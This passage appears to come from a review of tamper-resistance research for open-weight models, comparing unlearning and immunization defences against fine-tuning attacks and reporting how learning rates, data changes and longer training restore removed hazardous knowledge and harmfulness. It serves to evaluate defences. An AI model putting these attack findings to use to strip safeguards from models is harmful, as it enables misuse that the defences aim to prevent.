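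The attack data is a more likely cause of the gap than the learning rates, which were almost the same. Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 of the WMDP questions and tested on another 255, so the attacker practised on the same kind of question as those in the test. Their undefended model's score rose from 48.2 to 65.1 per cent after 180 questions. It can't have learned much biology from so few, and probably learned mostly how to answer questions of this type. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full biology test.

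The 62.5 per cent for RMU may therefore overstate how much biology the attacker recovered. The first study's test with documents may understate recovery, because 150 steps is a light attack and may have been too short to restore knowledge that was still in the weights. The defended models also differed. Li and colleagues applied RMU themselves and adjusted the result to keep at least 95 per cent of the original usefulness, while Rosati and colleagues downloaded a finished model. Neither study varied these factors separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

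### Relearning speed across methods

Rosati and colleagues ran the same attack on several other defences. The table shows the average number of steps before accuracy passed 60 per cent at four learning rates. Each run lasted at most 510 steps, and where the average reached that limit, the table gives the final accuracy instead.

| Defence | At release | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
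| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Only 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Only 46.8% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Only 50.6% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation | 27.5% | Only 45.6% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Only 44.4% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Only 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Only 47.6% | 126 |

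ELM is the unlearning method that Rosati and colleagues combined with SpecDef in their own experiments. The last row is a model from *Deep Ignorance*.

At the lowest learning rate, six of the seven defences for finished models kept accuracy below 60 per cent for all 510 steps. With TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, accuracy barely changed, so testing only this rate would have made TAR look nearly perfect. At five times that rate, the TAR model's accuracy passed 60 per cent in 126 steps. This was still about four times as long as the undefended model took, whereas RMU and RepNoise added only ten steps to the undefended model's time.

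GradDiff's average of 223 steps is misleading. The standard deviation was 248 steps and the average final accuracy was 57.4 per cent, which would fit two runs that passed the threshold within 100 steps and one that never did. An attacker can repeat a failed run with a different random seed, so the fastest run matters more than the average.

The model trained on filtered data was the slowest to pass 60 per cent at the highest learning rate, taking about five times as many steps as RMU. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering outlasts defences applied to finished models. However, the filtered model is a different network from the others, and the table has no unfiltered version of it for comparison. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version needs a learning rate of at least 10⁻⁵, so some of the delay may not be due to filtering. The filtered model also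 passed 60 per cent after no more than about 760 practice questions, which is another reason to think that models learn test-taking as well as biology from this attack.

Tests on harmful requests were just as sensitive to the learning rate. With RepNoise, the harmfulness score was still 0.098 after 2,597 steps at the lowest rate, but it passed 0.6 in 216 steps at five times that rate. The researchers also tracked how well each model predicted ordinary text. Their classifier sometimes labelled repetitive or broken text as harmful, so they could otherwise have mistaken a ruined model for a successful attack.

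### The 2024 durability study and wider searches

Small changes to an attack can reverse a test's result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) retested RepNoise and TAR. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original conclusions no longer held when Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with other random seeds or changed the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data.

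Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against many attacks, varying the training algorithm, schedule, batch size, data and learning rate, but even a long list of attacks can leave out one that works.

The 2024 study covered only two defences, both now old, and its lasting influence is on how researchers run tests. Rosati and colleagues followed its advice and shuffled the data differently for each seed. They also used models that other researchers had trained and published, because a badly reproduced defence would make the comparison unfair.

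*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) applied this lesson on a larger scale. It tests 21 open-weight models, including defended versions, against nine kinds of tampering, and searches for effective attack settings for each combination of model and attack. Current defences that developers build in during safety training largely failed against the attacks found this way.

### Fifteen defences and the attackers they assume

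Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen such defences to find a common reason why they fail, and grouped them by strategy. Twelve use anchoring, which is meant to keep the model from learning the harmful behaviour. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, use self-destruction, which is meant to make malicious training ruin the model.

The fifteen training objectives follow four templates. Each builds on an ordinary loss, L_align, that keeps the released model safe and useful.

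| Main term in the loss | Defences | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest L_align(θ + δ) over small changes δ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Changes no larger than those in training |
| −βL_mal + αR_purge | RepNoise, KT-IPA | Activations as they are before release |
| λR(θ′) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | Attacks like the short simulated one |
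| L_couple | SEAM, SDD | A link between harmful and benign behaviour that holds near the released weights |

In the first template, the defender finds the small change δ to the weights or activations that most damages safety, then trains the model to stay safe despite it. Vaccine does this with activations and VAA with weights. VAA also emphasizes the safety examples on which the model currently does worst. LoX gets a similar effect without training, by amplifying the main directions in which earlier safety training moved the weights.

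R_purge penalises useful information in the model's activations on malicious text. R(θ′) is the penalty computed on a copy of the model after a simulated attack. L_couple is low when progress on the malicious task harms benign performance. KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates.

In each case, the defender prepares for a limited attacker, and nothing maintains the protection after release. Once enough training has moved the weights outside the region the defender prepared for, the defender's training loss gives no reason to expect resistance. The defender can prepare for longer attacks but must eventually publish the model, and an attacker can then train for longer than the defender prepared for.

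### Seventy-two longer attacks

To test this argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chatbots (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). They then trained each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

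The evaluation measured each model at 21 points. The tested model answered 1,000 new harmful requests, and a separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the request. General ability was measured as average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end of training than at release, with an average rise of 0.372. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence than this count. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three epochs. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model.

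Attacks that made a model more harmful sometimes also reduced its general ability. This did not happen with Vaccine on Llama-2, where harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537, so the defence clearly failed. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. General ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on four-choice questions, so the model would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a capable assistant.

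VAA on Zephyr was the exception, as its harmfulness did not rise above 0.069 at any learning rate. But its general ability was only 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 by the end of the attack at the highest rate. By the 90 per cent standard from the gradient-sealing study, the model was not usable even before the attack. Its low harmfulness may therefore reflect damage done by the defence more than resistance to the attack.

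Each setting had only one run, and all the attacks used the same dataset. The researchers also used the 600 ability questions to choose settings for four of the defences, which may make those defences look less damaging than they are. None of the six defences comes from the second template, so the experiment adds no evidence about RepNoise. The experiment's main strength is that it used an ordinary attack, varying only the length and the learning rate, so the defences did not fail because of an attack designed to exploit their weaknesses.

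### When the attacker differs from the simulated one

Zloczower and colleagues kept the data fixed and trained for longer. Li and colleagues varied other parts of the attack. They tested four immunization methods: IMMA, MIMA (which extends IMMA to several concepts at once), CLAMP and condition-number immunization. They first attacked each immunized model the way its developers had, then changed the malicious data, the training settings or the starting weights. Each time, they attacked the original model in the same way for comparison.

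For image generators, the malicious task was to imitate an artist's style. The table gives the similarity gap ratio averaged over five artists, and a lower ratio means less protection. Li and colleagues tried two alternative learning rates and two changes to the starting weights, and the table shows the more effective of each pair.

| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| As in the developers' tests | 20.0 | 29.5 |
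| Different images of the same style | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Different captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Several changes to the data together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Different learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Different starting weights with the same outputs | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Every change weakened both methods, including the use of other images in the same style, which a real attacker would have anyway. When the learning rate or starting weights changed, the original models' similarity scores mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. The immunized models' scores rose in every case, by as much as 0.209 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratios therefore fell because the defences weakened, not because the undefended models did worse.

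Some methods lost more protection than others. For the artist Kelly McKernan, the combined data changes lowered IMMA's ratio from 23.6 to −1.5, but CLAMP's only from 37.2 to 31.9. CLAMP was designed to resist long attacks, and these results suggest that some of its protection also carries over to new data. CLAMP lost more protection when the training settings or starting weights changed.

MIMA did worst. Across four groups of two or three artists, its average ratio was 20.8 under the original attack, 8.2 with different captions and −5.3 with a different learning rate. In that last test, the immunized model imitated every artist in the four groups better than the original model did.

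In the car example, a linear probe on an image classifier averaged 22.7 per cent accuracy on the 196 car models after condition-number immunization, compared with 28.3 per cent for the original network. When the probe was trained with a different algorithm, it reached 30.4 per cent on the immunized network and 35.6 per cent on the original. The defence still lowered accuracy, but an attacker using this second algorithm did better on the immunized network than the expected attacker did on the original.

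Results on a second car dataset show why the ratio should be reported with the underlying accuracies. Under the original attack, condition-number immunization had a ratio of 35.6, its highest on any of the four image datasets, but average accuracy was only 7.8 per cent with the defence and 11.7 per cent without it. With the other training algorithm, the ratio fell to 10.1 and the immunized network's accuracy doubled to 15.6 per cent.

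### Preparing for the expected change

A defender who knows about these weaknesses could include the changes in the simulated attack. Li and colleagues tried this in two ways. First, they immunized a model with IMMA using five captions instead of one, then tested it against an attacker whose captions were not among the five. The extra captions did not help, as the average ratio was 8.8, compared with 9.1 without them.

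In the second test, the defender knew the exact learning rate the attacker would use and simulated attacks at that rate. This preparation did not improve resistance, although a known learning rate should have been the easiest change to prepare for. Compared with the same attack without preparation, the average ratio fell from 6.8 to 6.0 for IMMA and from 20.6 to 14.7 for CLAMP, so preparing may even have weakened CLAMP.

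TAR's developers had more success when they added a known attack to their simulations, so doing this can help, but not reliably. Li and colleagues tried only simple adjustments to existing methods and left the design of a better defence to future work.

### What a delay is worth

A defence that only delays an attacker can still be useful. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that durable safeguards could make misuse harder even when the attacker has the weights, although they warn against relying too heavily on current ones. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", where the aim is only to prevent accidents, from a "security regime", where a motivated attacker is trying to defeat the defence. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still prevent accidents.

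The same reasoning applies to casual misuse. Someone who follows a standard recipe once and gets a broken or unhelpful model may give up, while someone who knows how to try five learning rates will not. A delay might also help a company that inspects fine-tuning jobs on its own servers by giving it more time to notice a harmful one.

The delays measured so far add little to an attacker's computing costs. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, the 96 steps that TAR added at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would cost less than two dollars. Attackers probably spend more on skilled labour, suitable data and failed attempts, which a count of training steps leaves out.

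The forum post notes that these costs are for fairly small models and may not carry over to larger ones. The cost of an attack is the cost per step times the number of steps. Each step costs more on a larger model, but it is unclear whether overcoming a given defence would take more or fewer steps. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of this question.

No finite set of attacks can prove that a defence is permanent, because an unsuccessful attack shows only that its data, settings and number of steps were not enough. For example, Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether VAA on Zephyr, the exception in their results, would have withstood a longer attack. A test can support a narrower claim, such as that none of the listed attacks produced a usable model with a malicious score above 40 per cent within 10,000 steps. A mathematical proof could cover untried attacks, but only those that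 meet its assumptions, and the limit theorem for SpecDef already rules out lasting protection for one class of defences.
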